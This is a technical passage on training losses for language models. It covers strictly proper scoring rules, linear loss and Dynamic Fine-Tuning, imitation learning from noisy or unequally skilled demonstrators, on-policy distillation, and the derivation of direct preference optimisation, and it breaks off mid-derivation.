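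### Scoring one token at a time

Computing log loss requires only the probability the model gave to the text the expert wrote. Brier loss also requires the sum of the squared probabilities of every text she could have written. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, which is too many to sum over. José Bernardo showed in 1979 that log loss is essentially the only strictly proper loss that ignores the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur, so every alternative has some version of this problem.

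Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, get around it by scoring each token separately. If x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is the text before it, their Brier loss is, up to a constant,

Σ_t [ Σ_v π(v|x_<t)² − 2π(x_t|x_<t) ]

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary, and the model already computes a probability for every token in it. The loss at each position is strictly proper for the next token. A model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the distribution over whole texts right, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. As with log loss, minimising the loss guarantees the right next-token distribution only after openings that occur in the expert's text.

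They do the same with the spherical score, π(x_t)/‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of squared probabilities. If the true distribution is p, the expected score is ‖p‖ times the cosine of the angle between p and π. It is highest when p and π point in the same direction, which for probability distributions means they are equal. For the three-action expert, the honest report scores 0.678 and the overconfident one 0.650.

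### The same minimiser, but different training

Shao and colleagues first trained translation and summarisation models from scratch. On all three datasets (English–German, English–French and CNN/DailyMail news summaries), log loss converged fastest and gave the best results, followed by the spherical score and then Brier loss.

They suggest that log loss may benefit from larger gradients early in training. We can check this by working out how strongly each loss raises the score of an observed token, where the scores are the numbers the model exponentiates to get probabilities. If the token has probability π and S is the sum of squared probabilities over the vocabulary, the slopes are:

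- Log: 1 − π
- Spherical: (π/√S)(1 − π²/S)
- Brier: 2π(1 + S − 2π)

An untrained model gives each of 32,000 tokens a probability of about 1/32,000. The slopes are then about 1 for log loss, 1/179 for spherical and 1/16,000 for Brier, which is also the order in which the losses performed. The overall size of the gradients can't fully explain this order, because Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, largely cancels it. But Adam does not remove the imbalance between tokens. Under Brier loss, the slope for an observed token with probability 0.001 is about 80 times smaller than for one with probability 0.1, whereas under log loss it is slightly larger.

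Hyperparameters may also matter. Shao and colleagues took theirs from earlier work that used log loss, without retuning them, so their comparison of models trained from scratch favours log loss by an unknown amount.

The results were different when training started with log loss and switched to another loss for the last part. The table reports BLEU for translation and ROUGE-1 for summaries, which both measure overlap with human-written references on a scale of 0 to 100. The LLaMA rows show averages over four translation directions for models fine-tuned with each loss on 52,000 instruction-following examples.

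| Task | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, small transformer | 27.61 | 28.01 | 28.07 |
| English–French, larger transformer | 41.92 | 42.50 | 42.09 |
| News summaries, small transformer | 39.72 | 40.20 | 40.20 |
| Translation, LLaMA-7B | 17.60 | 20.93 | 20.99 |
| Translation, LLaMA-13B | 20.74 | 22.36 | 22.09 |
| News summaries, LLaMA-7B | 28.66 | 32.15 | 30.89 |

On the English–German test set, log loss got significantly worse during this fine-tuning while BLEU improved. That could not happen if the model had already matched the true distribution, since every strictly proper loss is lowest there. Improving one loss can worsen another because limited data, limited capacity or unfinished training has kept the model from matching that distribution. BLEU is also a poor measure of the whole distribution. Shao and colleagues generated translations with beam search,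 which looks for highly probable outputs, so the probabilities of unlikely translations hardly affected the score.

The conflict seems to depend on which loss is used for training. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) tracked a Brier-based score and log loss while training ordinary language models, and found a correlation of −0.966 between them (the score rises as the loss falls).

A loss that is nearly flat around its minimum can also cause problems. Label smoothing, a common safeguard against overconfidence, moves a small part of the target probability, say 10%, from the observed token to the whole vocabulary. Shao and colleagues consider a case with 100 labels in which a model gives the observed label probability 1 despite the smoothing. Its expected log loss is infinite, but its Brier score falls only from 0.812 to 0.802 and its spherical score from 0.9011 to 0.9010. The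 Brier and spherical losses therefore barely penalise this departure from the smoothed target, even though that target is still their unique minimiser. In experiments on ten small translation datasets, further training of a log-loss model with the smoothed Brier score slightly lowered its average BLEU, from 33.91 to 33.80. Adding a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probability was below the smoothing floor raised it to 34.49.

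Different strictly proper losses also produce different models when the models state their probabilities in words. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used five such losses as reinforcement learning rewards to train the same 120-billion-parameter model to forecast news events. The log-trained model had the best log score and the smallest calibration error (0.043, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies). The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, but only narrowly (0.1648 against 0.1653). The model trained with a rule sensitive mainly to probabilities near 0.5 did worst on both scores and had a calibration error of 0.095. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many good forecasts were far from 0.5, where that rule is almost flat. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small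 differences may be noise.

### Squared error on vectors and on tokens

Squared error arose differently in continuous language flows, which generate text by gradually turning random noise into a sequence of vectors, one for each token. At each stage, the model predicts token probabilities and averages the tokens' vectors, weighted by those probabilities. Training can then minimise the squared error between this average and the correct token's vector.

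*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) points out that different token distributions can have the same average vector. Suppose four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Splitting the probability equally between the first and third gives an average of (0, 0), and so does splitting it equally between the second and fourth. Squared error on the vectors is therefore proper but not strictly proper for the token distribution. The problem is unavoidable in the paper's larger model, which has 50,257 tokens and vectors of only 768 numbers. Applying Brier loss to the token probabilities removes the ambiguity.

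Jiang and colleagues took a model pretrained with log loss and trained it on about 614 million more tokens. They measured generative perplexity, which is how poorly GPT-2 predicts the generated text, and dataset perplexity, which is how poorly the trained model predicts real text. Lower is better for both, and the table gives averages over three runs with the token vectors frozen.

| Loss | Generative, OpenWebText | Dataset, OpenWebText | Generative, One Billion Word | Dataset, One Billion Word |
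|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on vectors | 43.71 | 40.41 | 83.63 | 54.38 |
| Log | 53.59 | 38.39 | 89.87 | 46.36 |
| Brier on tokens | 34.87 | 41.62 | 80.08 | 55.45 |

Brier loss produced text with the lowest generative perplexity, as measured by GPT-2, while log loss gave real text the highest probability. When dataset perplexity was computed a second way, Brier loss did better on OpenWebText (27.22 against 28.29) but not on One Billion Word. As in the translation experiments, switching to Brier loss after pretraining improved the generated text by one measure without clearly improving the fit to the data. Generative perplexity is an imperfect measure of quality because a model can lower it by writing safer, more repetitive text.

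### Maximising the probability itself

Maximising the probability of each observed token means minimising the linear loss 1 − π(x_t|x_<t), the chance that a token sampled from the model differs from the one in the demonstration. For any preceding text, let p be the expert's distribution over the next token. As with single actions, the expected loss 1 − Σ_y p(y)π(y) is lowest when π puts all its probability on the expert's most likely next token, or divides it in any way among tokens that tie for most likely.

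That policy need not write her most common text. Suppose she starts with A 60% of the time and then chooses among ten equally likely endings, and otherwise starts with B and always ends the same way. The policy starts with A and produces a text that she writes 6% of the time, though she writes the B text 40% of the time. Minimising linear loss on whole texts would select the B text. With log loss, scoring tokens and scoring whole texts give the same result, because the log losses of the tokens add up to the log loss of the text.

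Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study a family of losses that runs from log loss to linear loss and beyond:

(1 − π^α)/α

It approaches log loss as α goes to 0 and equals linear loss at α = 1. For α between 0 and 1, minimising the expected loss means maximising Σ p(y)π(y)^α with the probabilities adding to 1. At the maximum p(y)π(y)^(α−1) is the same for every token, so

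π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5, the three-action expert's probabilities become about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). When α is 1 or more, the most likely token gets all the probability.

This formula also describes sampling at a temperature of 1 − α, a standard way to make a model's output less random by raising its token probabilities to a power and rescaling them. With unlimited data and a model that can represent the expert, training with these losses would therefore give the same result as training with log loss and sampling at that temperature. Any advantage over that approach has to come from finite data, limited models or the way training proceeds.

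### Dynamic Fine-Tuning has the same gradient

The best-known method of this kind has a different motivation. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the gradient of log loss as if it came from reinforcement learning, with a reward for reproducing the demonstration. In this form the reward is 1/π, so it is huge when the model considers the demonstration unlikely. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the log loss of each token by the token's probability:

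−sg(π) log π

Here sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the factor as a constant. The gradient is therefore

−π ∇log π = −π · (∇π/π) = −∇π

which is exactly the gradient of 1 − π. DFT and linear loss take the same steps if they start from the same model and see the same data, even though the loss values on the screen differ. Li and colleagues also call the two essentially equivalent. The stop-gradient is indispensable. The derivative of −π log π without it is −1 − log π, which is positive when π is below 1/e, or about 0.37. Training would push the probabilities of those tokens down to zero.

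The derivation also casts doubt on the original diagnosis. Wu and colleagues and *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) say that the gradient of log loss becomes extremely large for unlikely tokens. That is true of the derivative with respect to the correct token's probability π, but a network produces scores, and the slope with respect to the correct token's score is 1 − π, which never exceeds 1. Linear loss has slope π(1 − π), so the two losses differ mainly in how much they weight unlikely tokens. At π = 0.01, the slope is 0.99 for log loss and about 0.01 for linear loss.

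If DFT and linear loss are the same method, separate experiments should give similar results. Wu and colleagues tested DFT, and Li and colleagues tested linear loss, on the same four models and five mathematics benchmarks. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Log (Wu) | DFT (Wu) | Log (Li) | Linear (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.33 | 11.02 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 9.82 | 18.15 | 11.10 | 19.11 |
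| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.01 | 31.58 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.62 | 37.15 | 22.67 | 36.51 |

DFT and linear loss are never more than 1.2 points apart, although the two groups trained on samples of different sizes.

Wu and colleagues also tried weighting each response by its total probability, which corresponds to linear loss on whole texts. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 15.75, about the same as its score of 15.92 before fine-tuning. This is probably because long responses have tiny probabilities, which leave almost no gradient to learn from. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 200-token response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

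### Where linear loss wins and where it loses

Li and colleagues argue that the better loss depends on the model's prior knowledge, which they measure by the average probability it gives to the demonstrated tokens before fine-tuning. For the mathematics data, this probability is about 0.8, and linear loss performs much better than log loss. Linear loss also performs better on programming, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averages 77.8 with linear loss and 74.7 with log loss. On medical questions, where the average probability is between 0.5 and 0.6, log loss scores at most 1.7 points higher than linear loss, and slightly lower on one of four models.

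Log loss does clearly better than linear loss when the model starts with little relevant knowledge. In one test, models solve puzzles by reading words drawn with text characters, and the correct tokens start with average probabilities between 0.01 and 0.07. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles after training with log loss and none after training with linear loss. The three other models solved at most 1.3% with log loss and none with linear loss. In seven languages with little training data, two models averaged scores of 16.1 and 16.2 with log loss, and 11.5 and 13.3 with linear loss. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a test of factual knowledge, where log loss raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

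Linear loss fails on the puzzles because its gradient almost vanishes for tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Impropriety isn't the cause, since each puzzle has one correct answer, so the most likely token is the right one and the loss has its minimum in the right place. The same problem can arise when the expert's choices vary. Suppose the expert chooses action 1 60% of the time and action 2 40%, and the model starts with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. Linear loss favours action 1, but its initial gradient is about 300 times smaller than that of log loss, so after a training run of ordinary length the model may still favour action 2.

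Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) observed this directly in *PriFT*. They sorted the tokens in held-out medical answers by the probability the model gave them before DFT training. After training, the highest of these probabilities had risen almost to 1, and the lowest had fallen towards zero.

The effect of replacing log loss also seems to depend on model size. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on general instructions and had an automatic judge compare the responses. Adjusted for response length, the linear-loss version's win rate was 41% at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. But the larger models also had lower learning rates and smaller batches, so size may not be the only cause.

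Errors in the demonstrations may explain part of linear loss's advantage. Li and colleagues prove that linear loss initially improves a strong model faster than log loss if a sufficient share of the labels are wrong. If none are wrong, the same calculation favours log loss. In their experiment with multiple-choice science questions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on clean data scored 95.0% with log loss and 93.4% with linear loss. After they corrupted some of the training answers, it scored 27.0% with log loss and 91.6% with linear loss. The log-loss score probably fell because the model fitted the individual errors in the finite training set. The population minimum of log loss can't explain the drop, because the correct answer remains the most probable one when a small share of answers are randomly wrong.

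### One correct answer or a whole distribution

A model trained with an improper loss can also score better on mathematics for a simpler reason, which is that the expert's distribution is the wrong target when only the final answer counts. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, the demonstrations get each step right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong. A model that reproduces the distribution of the demonstrations exactly solves 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, of the problems, while one that always takes the most common step solves all of them.

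In this example, sampling the log-loss model at temperature 0 would work just as well. Both groups ran their mathematics tests at temperature 1, so the large gains in the table may come partly from less random output rather than better reasoning. Li and colleagues ran their medical and puzzle tests at temperature 0, and linear loss had no clear advantage in either. But the tasks also differ in how much the models already knew, so temperature may not explain the difference in results. A fair test would compare both losses on the same task, each at its best temperature.

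Linear loss is at a disadvantage when the model should also learn how the expert's choices vary, because its minimiser keeps only her most frequent choice. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in real text. DFT pushed many tokens to very high or very low probabilities, and the low-probability tokens were mostly connecting words and punctuation, where several choices are often acceptable.

This loss of variety matters even in mathematics if the model gets several attempts. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem and measured the average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once.

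| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20.95 | 64.12 |
| Log loss | 23.54 | 55.52 |
| DFT | 35.89 | 53.86 |
| Fixed weights (PriFT-prob) | 39.65 | 68.62 |

Models trained with DFT are much more accurate on a single attempt than models trained with log loss, but they solve slightly fewer problems in 16 attempts. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations with either loss reduced the number of problems solved at least once.

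PriFT-prob, in the last row, is a compromise. It weights each token's log loss by the probability the model gave that token before fine-tuning. If π₀ is the original model, the population minimiser is proportional to p(y)π₀(y). This is still not the expert's policy, but it gives some probability to every token that both the expert and the original model might use. Because the weights are fixed, they also can't reinforce themselves during training as they do in DFT. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) had already found that DFT moves the model steadily away from its starting distribution.

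Losing variety can also limit what a model gains from later training. Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. The version fine-tuned with log loss gained 19.5 points of average accuracy and reached 42.7%. The DFT version started well ahead but gained only 3.3 points and reached 39.6%. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the log-loss version again gained more (14.4 points against 3.8), but the DFT version still finished ahead, at 35.2% against 32.2%.

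## Learning from demonstrators who are noisy or differ in skill

Large collections of demonstrations usually come from many people of varying skill. Minimising a strictly proper loss recovers the distribution that produced the data, which here mixes skilled and unskilled behaviour. But the developer wants the policy of the skilled demonstrators, or one that even they only approximate.

### The average of two demonstrators

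Suppose two people contribute equally many recordings of one situation with three actions. The skilled one chooses the actions with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the unskilled one with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). These numbers come from a worked example by Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. In the pooled data the three actions have frequencies (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which give these expected log losses:

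| Policy | Log loss on pooled data |
|---|---|
| Skilled (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.055 |
| Unskilled (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.031 |
| Average (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.950 |

The average of the demonstrators' policies is the only policy that minimises the loss, and the skilled policy has the highest loss of the three. More recordings would only bring the learner closer to the average.

If action 1 earns 1 and the others earn nothing, the learner earns 0.6, while the skilled demonstrator earns 0.8. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that the log-loss minimiser can never beat the best of several equally represented experts, because its reward is the average of theirs. Sampling at a low temperature can beat them all, and in the example it picks action 1 every time. They also trained one chess model on games by players rated at most 1000 and another on games by players rated at most 1300.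 At a temperature near zero, both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, perhaps because their moves varied less. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) points out that the method needs the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. For example, if two of three demonstrators always make the same mistake, the learner will always make it too.

A learner that can see what has happened so far, as a language model can, changes how much weight it gives each demonstrator. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that under log loss, each demonstrator's weight is the probability that they produced the text so far. Suppose the situation in the example repeats. After action 1, the odds are two to one that the skilled demonstrator is acting, so the learner picks action 1 again with probability 0.67. After a mistake, meaning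 any other action, the odds are three to one that the unskilled demonstrator is acting, so the learner acts more like that demonstrator and its probability of picking action 1 falls to 0.5.

### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Beliaev and colleagues use one more piece of information, which is who made each recording. Their model gives demonstrator i an expertise level between 0 and 1 in each state s:

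ρ_i(s) = σ(⟨f(s), ω_i⟩)

The vector f(s) lists how much each of several skills matters in the state, ω_i lists how good the demonstrator is at each skill, and the sigmoid σ converts the resulting score to a number between 0 and 1. With a finite set A of actions, the demonstrator's policy is

π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s))/|A|

In state s, demonstrator i follows the target policy π* with probability ρ_i(s), her expertise in that state, and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. If the skilled demonstrator in the example has expertise 1, the unskilled one has expertise 1/7, since 0.8/7 + (6/7)/3 = 0.4. Training fits π*, the state vectors and the demonstrator vectors together by minimising the log loss of each demonstrator's modelled policy π_i on her recordings.

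The true policy minimises the loss because log loss is proper and the true parameters give the actual distribution for every demonstrator. Behaviour cloning makes the same prediction for every demonstrator, so its lowest possible loss is higher unless they all behave identically.

This does not prove that the true policy is the only minimiser. Strict properness determines each π_i, but several combinations of policy and expertise may produce the same π_i.

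### Which wrong policies fit equally well

Let u be the uniform distribution over actions. If a policy π′ with expertise levels ρ′_i makes the same predictions as the truth, then ρ_i(π* − u) = ρ′_i(π′ − u), and so

π′ = u + c(π* − u), where c = ρ_i/ρ′_i

In any one state, c must be the same for all demonstrators. The wrong policies that fit are therefore flattened (c below 1) or sharpened (c above 1) versions of the target, as long as no probability is negative and no expertise level exceeds 1.

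In the example, c = 10/7 gives the policy (1, 0, 0), with expertise levels of 0.7 and 0.1. The first demonstrator then takes action 1 with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8, and the second with probability 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4, as before. These probabilities could arise because the target policy randomises and the first demonstrator follows it perfectly, because it always takes action 1 and she sometimes errs, or from anything in between.

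Replacing log loss with Brier loss would not distinguish two policies that make the same predictions, because any loss computed from those predictions is equal for both. Strict properness means that only the true distribution of the data minimises the expected loss. Recovering the policy from that distribution also requires identifiability, meaning that no other policy predicts the same distribution.

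Because c is positive, all the tied policies rank the actions in the same order, so the tie doesn't affect the behaviour of a learner that always takes its top-ranked action. The tie matters when the target policy is random and the learner should reproduce its probabilities.

If each demonstrator's expertise is the same in every state, c is a single number for the whole task, and the data can sometimes determine it. It cannot exceed 1 if there is a state where the target never takes some action, and it cannot be below 1 if one demonstrator is perfect. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives a similar condition for mislabelled data with two classes: the clean distributions are identifiable if neither can be written as a mixture that includes the other.

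When expertise varies by state, Beliaev and colleagues restore uniqueness by assuming that the state vectors are known and overlap. For every state s₀ there must be other states with f(s₀) = Σ_k α_k f(s_k), and no constants with C₀ ≠ 1 may satisfy

σ⁻¹(ρ_i(s₀)/C₀) = Σ_k α_k σ⁻¹(ρ_i(s_k)/C_k) for every demonstrator i

Here C_k is the value of c in state s_k. Under this condition, changing c in one state would force changes in expertise elsewhere that are inconsistent with the data.

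Their example has two more states. State 1 is the situation above and needs only the first skill, state 3 needs only the second, and state 2 needs both, so f(s₂) = f(s₁) + f(s₃). In state 3 the demonstrators swap roles, and in state 2 both follow the target policy (0, 0.5, 0.5). If the model uses the wrong policy (1, 0, 0) in state 1, the first demonstrator's expertise there drops to 0.7, a score of 0.85 before the sigmoid. Her score in state 3 is at most −1.79, so her score in state 2, which is the sum of the two, is at most −0.94, and her expertise there is at most 0.28. The model then predicts that she takes action 1 in state 2 at least 24% of the time, but she never does.

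This argument depends on knowing the state vectors. With two skills and two demonstrators, a model that also learns the vectors can produce any expertise levels required, and the tie returns. Beliaev and colleagues learned the vectors in practice, so the uniqueness result does not cover their full method.

These results also depend heavily on the assumption that errors are uniformly random. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) instead lets all demonstrators share an unknown suboptimal policy, which allows for systematic mistakes. But in a plain mixture like this, swapping the good and bad policies and replacing each expertise level α with 1 − α gives the same data, so identifying the good policy requires a further assumption.

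### What the 2022 experiments found

Beliaev and colleagues compared their method with behaviour cloning and other baselines. In a grid world where the learner must avoid obstacles, one demonstrator had expertise 0.99 and nine had 0.01. Their method earned an average reward of 0.91, and behaviour cloning earned 0.18. When all ten demonstrators had expertise 0.99, their method earned 0.94, but behaviour cloning still earned only 0.63. These demonstrators were equally skilled, so part of the gap must have had a cause other than estimating differences in skill.

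The strongest evidence comes from a sequence of three tasks with three demonstrators, each of whom was expert at one task and acted randomly 99% of the time in the other two. The method scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for behaviour cloning. Without state-dependent expertise, the method scored 0.19.

Gains on human data were smaller. On a robot-arm task, the method's average success across seven mixtures of demonstrators was 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for recurrent behaviour cloning, and the two tied when they used all the data. In chess endgames, the estimated expertise of five groups of players rose with their ratings, but only from 0.921 to 0.933. These tests measured reward or rankings, so we can't tell from them which of the equally good policies the method found.

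### One noisy expert and a long task

Sriraman and colleagues study a single expert whose actions are sometimes corrupted. The learner sees

π*_η = (1 − η)π* + ην

where η is the noise level and ν is the distribution of the noisy actions. The aim is to match the clean policy π*, but behaviour cloning converges to π*_η.

If the developer knows η and ν, there is a simple correction, which is to add the same noise to the learner's policy before computing the log loss. The clean policy is then identifiable wherever there are data, since subtracting ην and dividing by 1 − η recovers it. The difficulty is how much data this takes. In terms of the squared Hellinger distance between trajectories, the corrected method satisfies

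D²(P^π̂, P^π*) ≲ (1 + ηκ)(1 − η)^−(H+2) · log(|Π|/δ)/n

The constant κ is an upper bound on the ratio of an action's probability under the noise to its probability under any policy that uses it. It equals 1 for deterministic policies. With 10% noise, the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2) is about 3.5 for 10 steps and 46,000 for 100 steps. Sriraman and colleagues also construct tasks where every method that learns only from recordings needs exponentially many recordings.

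The cause is poor coverage. A noisy action can take the expert off her usual path, and the recording continues from wherever she ends up. If 10% of actions are noisy, only about one recording in 38,000 has no noisy actions in its first 100 steps, so the data may contain almost no states from late in a clean run.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

On-policy distillation is similar to DAgger. A student model writes its own text, and a teacher model labels each point with what it would have written next. The student learns from these labels but does not follow them while writing, so an error in one label does not change the text that the teacher labels next.

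Sriraman and colleagues compare the noisy expert's answers with the student's predictions, after adding the same noise to both, in the states the student visits. If D²_own is the squared Hellinger distance between the two, then

D²(P^π̂, P^π*) ≲ (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)² · D²_own

With 10% noise, 1/(1 − η)² is about 1.2 for a task of any length. (If κ can be arbitrarily large, a weaker bound holds that grows with √H.) Their algorithm, NAIL, reduces the right-hand side by keeping a weighted average of candidate policies and shifting weight towards those that best predict the expert's answers. After n rounds, the expected squared distance from the clean expert is at most of order (H/(1 − η))√(log|Π|/n). The number of rounds needed therefore grows at most in proportion to H², and they prove that in the worst case it must grow at least in proportion to H. With a clean expert, by contrast, asking questions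 did not generally improve the dependence on H.

### When nobody knows the noise

Asking an expert questions does not solve the identification problem. If her answers have frequencies (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), she may intend to randomise in those proportions, with no noise, or she may always intend action 1, with 30% uniform noise. Both explanations predict the same answers to every question.

Sriraman and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the clean expert is deterministic, that the noise level is at most α, and that the noise gives no action a probability above b, where α(1 + b) < 1. The right action then has a probability of at least 1 − α, and every other action has a probability of at most αb, which is smaller than 1 − α. For example, with 32,000 tokens and 90% uniform noise, the right token has a probability of just over 10% and every other token about 0.003%.

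Their algorithm for this case counts how often each candidate policy disagrees with the expert's answers, and its bound does not depend on H. This zero-one loss is enough because the clean expert is deterministic. Without that assumption, even a strictly proper loss would score the two explanations equally.

### Experiments with noisy and mismatched teachers

Sriraman and colleagues first tested small transformers that added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote out each running total. The expert's digits had 20% noise, and all its digits after the first error were random, so only about 0.3% of demonstrations were free of errors. Behaviour cloning and two standard forms of on-policy distillation failed, while two versions based on NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Both NAIL versions always wrote the student's most probable token, whereas standard distillation samples tokens. This difference mattered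 because a single wrong total in the student's text made the teacher's later answers useless.

The successful students trained directly on the noisy answers, without the correction for noise. They could get every total right because the correct digit was still the teacher's most probable answer, at 83%. The experiment therefore shows that the students recovered the clean expert's top choice, which is all this task requires.

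In a second experiment, a 270-million-parameter student learned to solve school mathematics problems from a 1-billion-parameter teacher. At temperature 4, the teacher solved none of the problems. Students trained by behaviour cloning or standard distillation also ended at 0%, while students that wrote their most probable tokens improved on their initial 9%. Raising the temperature does not change the ranking of a teacher's tokens, so the teacher's answers still contained useful information. With the teacher at temperature 1, all the on-policy methods beat behaviour cloning, but this may be because the small student could not represent the teacher.

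With several teachers, the standard form of on-policy distillation also changes the target. It minimises reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's outputs instead of the teachers'. With one teacher that the student can represent, minimising KL in either direction recovers that teacher's policy. With several, Di and colleagues prove that minimising reverse KL gives a normalised weighted geometric mean of the teachers' distributions, whereas minimising log loss gives their weighted arithmetic mean. Suppose there are ten possible responses, and an expert with weight 0.9 gives the correct one probability 0.99. If the other teacher guesses uniformly, the student gives the correct response probability 0.98 under reverse KL and 0.90 under log loss. If the other teacher gives it probability 10⁻²⁰, those probabilities fall to 0.38 and 0.89.

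A more capable teacher is not always a better one. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strongest teacher tested was the least effective, because it did not assign higher token probabilities to the student's correct solutions than to the incorrect ones. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that some teachers improved their students even on training problems the teachers could not solve.

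The student's text does not always need to come from the current version of the student. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) collected text from the initial student once and trained on the teacher's responses to it. This beat continual on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs. Both methods use the teacher's responses to text the student wrote, so the result does not contradict the theoretical argument against learning only from a noisy teacher's own trajectories.

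## Direct preference optimisation when its assumptions hold

Many people who could not write a good summary can tell which of two summaries is better. Developers therefore train language models on comparisons as well as demonstrations. They show someone a prompt x and two responses, and record which one she prefers.

Preference data record which of two responses people chose. They contain no demonstrations of the target policy, even noisy ones, so the learner has to infer from these choices how often it should give each response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO for this purpose. Minimising the DPO loss recovers the target policy exactly if data are unlimited, the learner can represent every policy, people's choices follow a simple statistical model, and the comparisons link all the responses together.

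### Scores behind the choices

The statistical model is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

p(y ≻ y′|x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = e^r(x, y) / (e^r(x, y) + e^r(x, y′))

Here y ≻ y′ means that y wins the comparison, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Zermelo called the values of e^r *Spielstärken* (playing strengths). Researchers who train language models usually call r the reward.

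Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards (ln 6, ln 3, 0), so their strengths are 6, 3 and 1. Response 1 then beats response 2 with probability 6/9 = 2/3 and response 3 with probability 6/7, while response 2 beats response 3 with probability 3/4. The corresponding odds are 2 to 1, 6 to 1 and 3 to 1.

Bradley–Terry assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If response A is preferred to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, then A must be preferred to C at 6 to 1. This is a strong assumption, and circular preferences would violate it. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but under Bradley–Terry nine numbers determine all 45 probabilities.

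Adding 5 to every reward changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. Doubling every reward raises the odds that response 1 beats response 2 from 2:1 to 4:1, and its probability of winning from 2/3 to 4/5. Comparisons can therefore determine the scale of the rewards but not their zero point.

### The target policy

Before DPO, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons by minimising log loss. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to look for the policy that maximises

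Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x))

The sum is the expected reward. The KL term penalises distance from the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model before preference training, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate.

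The best policy has a closed form. For one prompt, dropping x from the notation, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective, the terms containing π_ref cancel and leave

β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

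The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser.

In the example, let the reference policy be uniform and β = 1. The target policy is then proportional to (6, 3, 1), which gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

In preference training, the "true policy" depends on the developer's choice of β and π_ref as well as on people's preferences. With β = 0.5, the same rewards give probabilities proportional to (36, 9, 1), or about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). With β = 1 and a reference policy of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), they give (0.29, 0.43, 0.29), so the second response becomes the most likely even though people prefer the first.

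### From the objective to a loss on comparisons

The formula for π* is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing it by putting the expression for r(y) into the Bradley–Terry model. Both rewards contain the same term β log Z, which disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

p(y ≻ y′) = σ(β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)))

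This equation expresses people's preferences in terms of the policy that the developer wants. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy π under training and applies log loss to the recorded choices:

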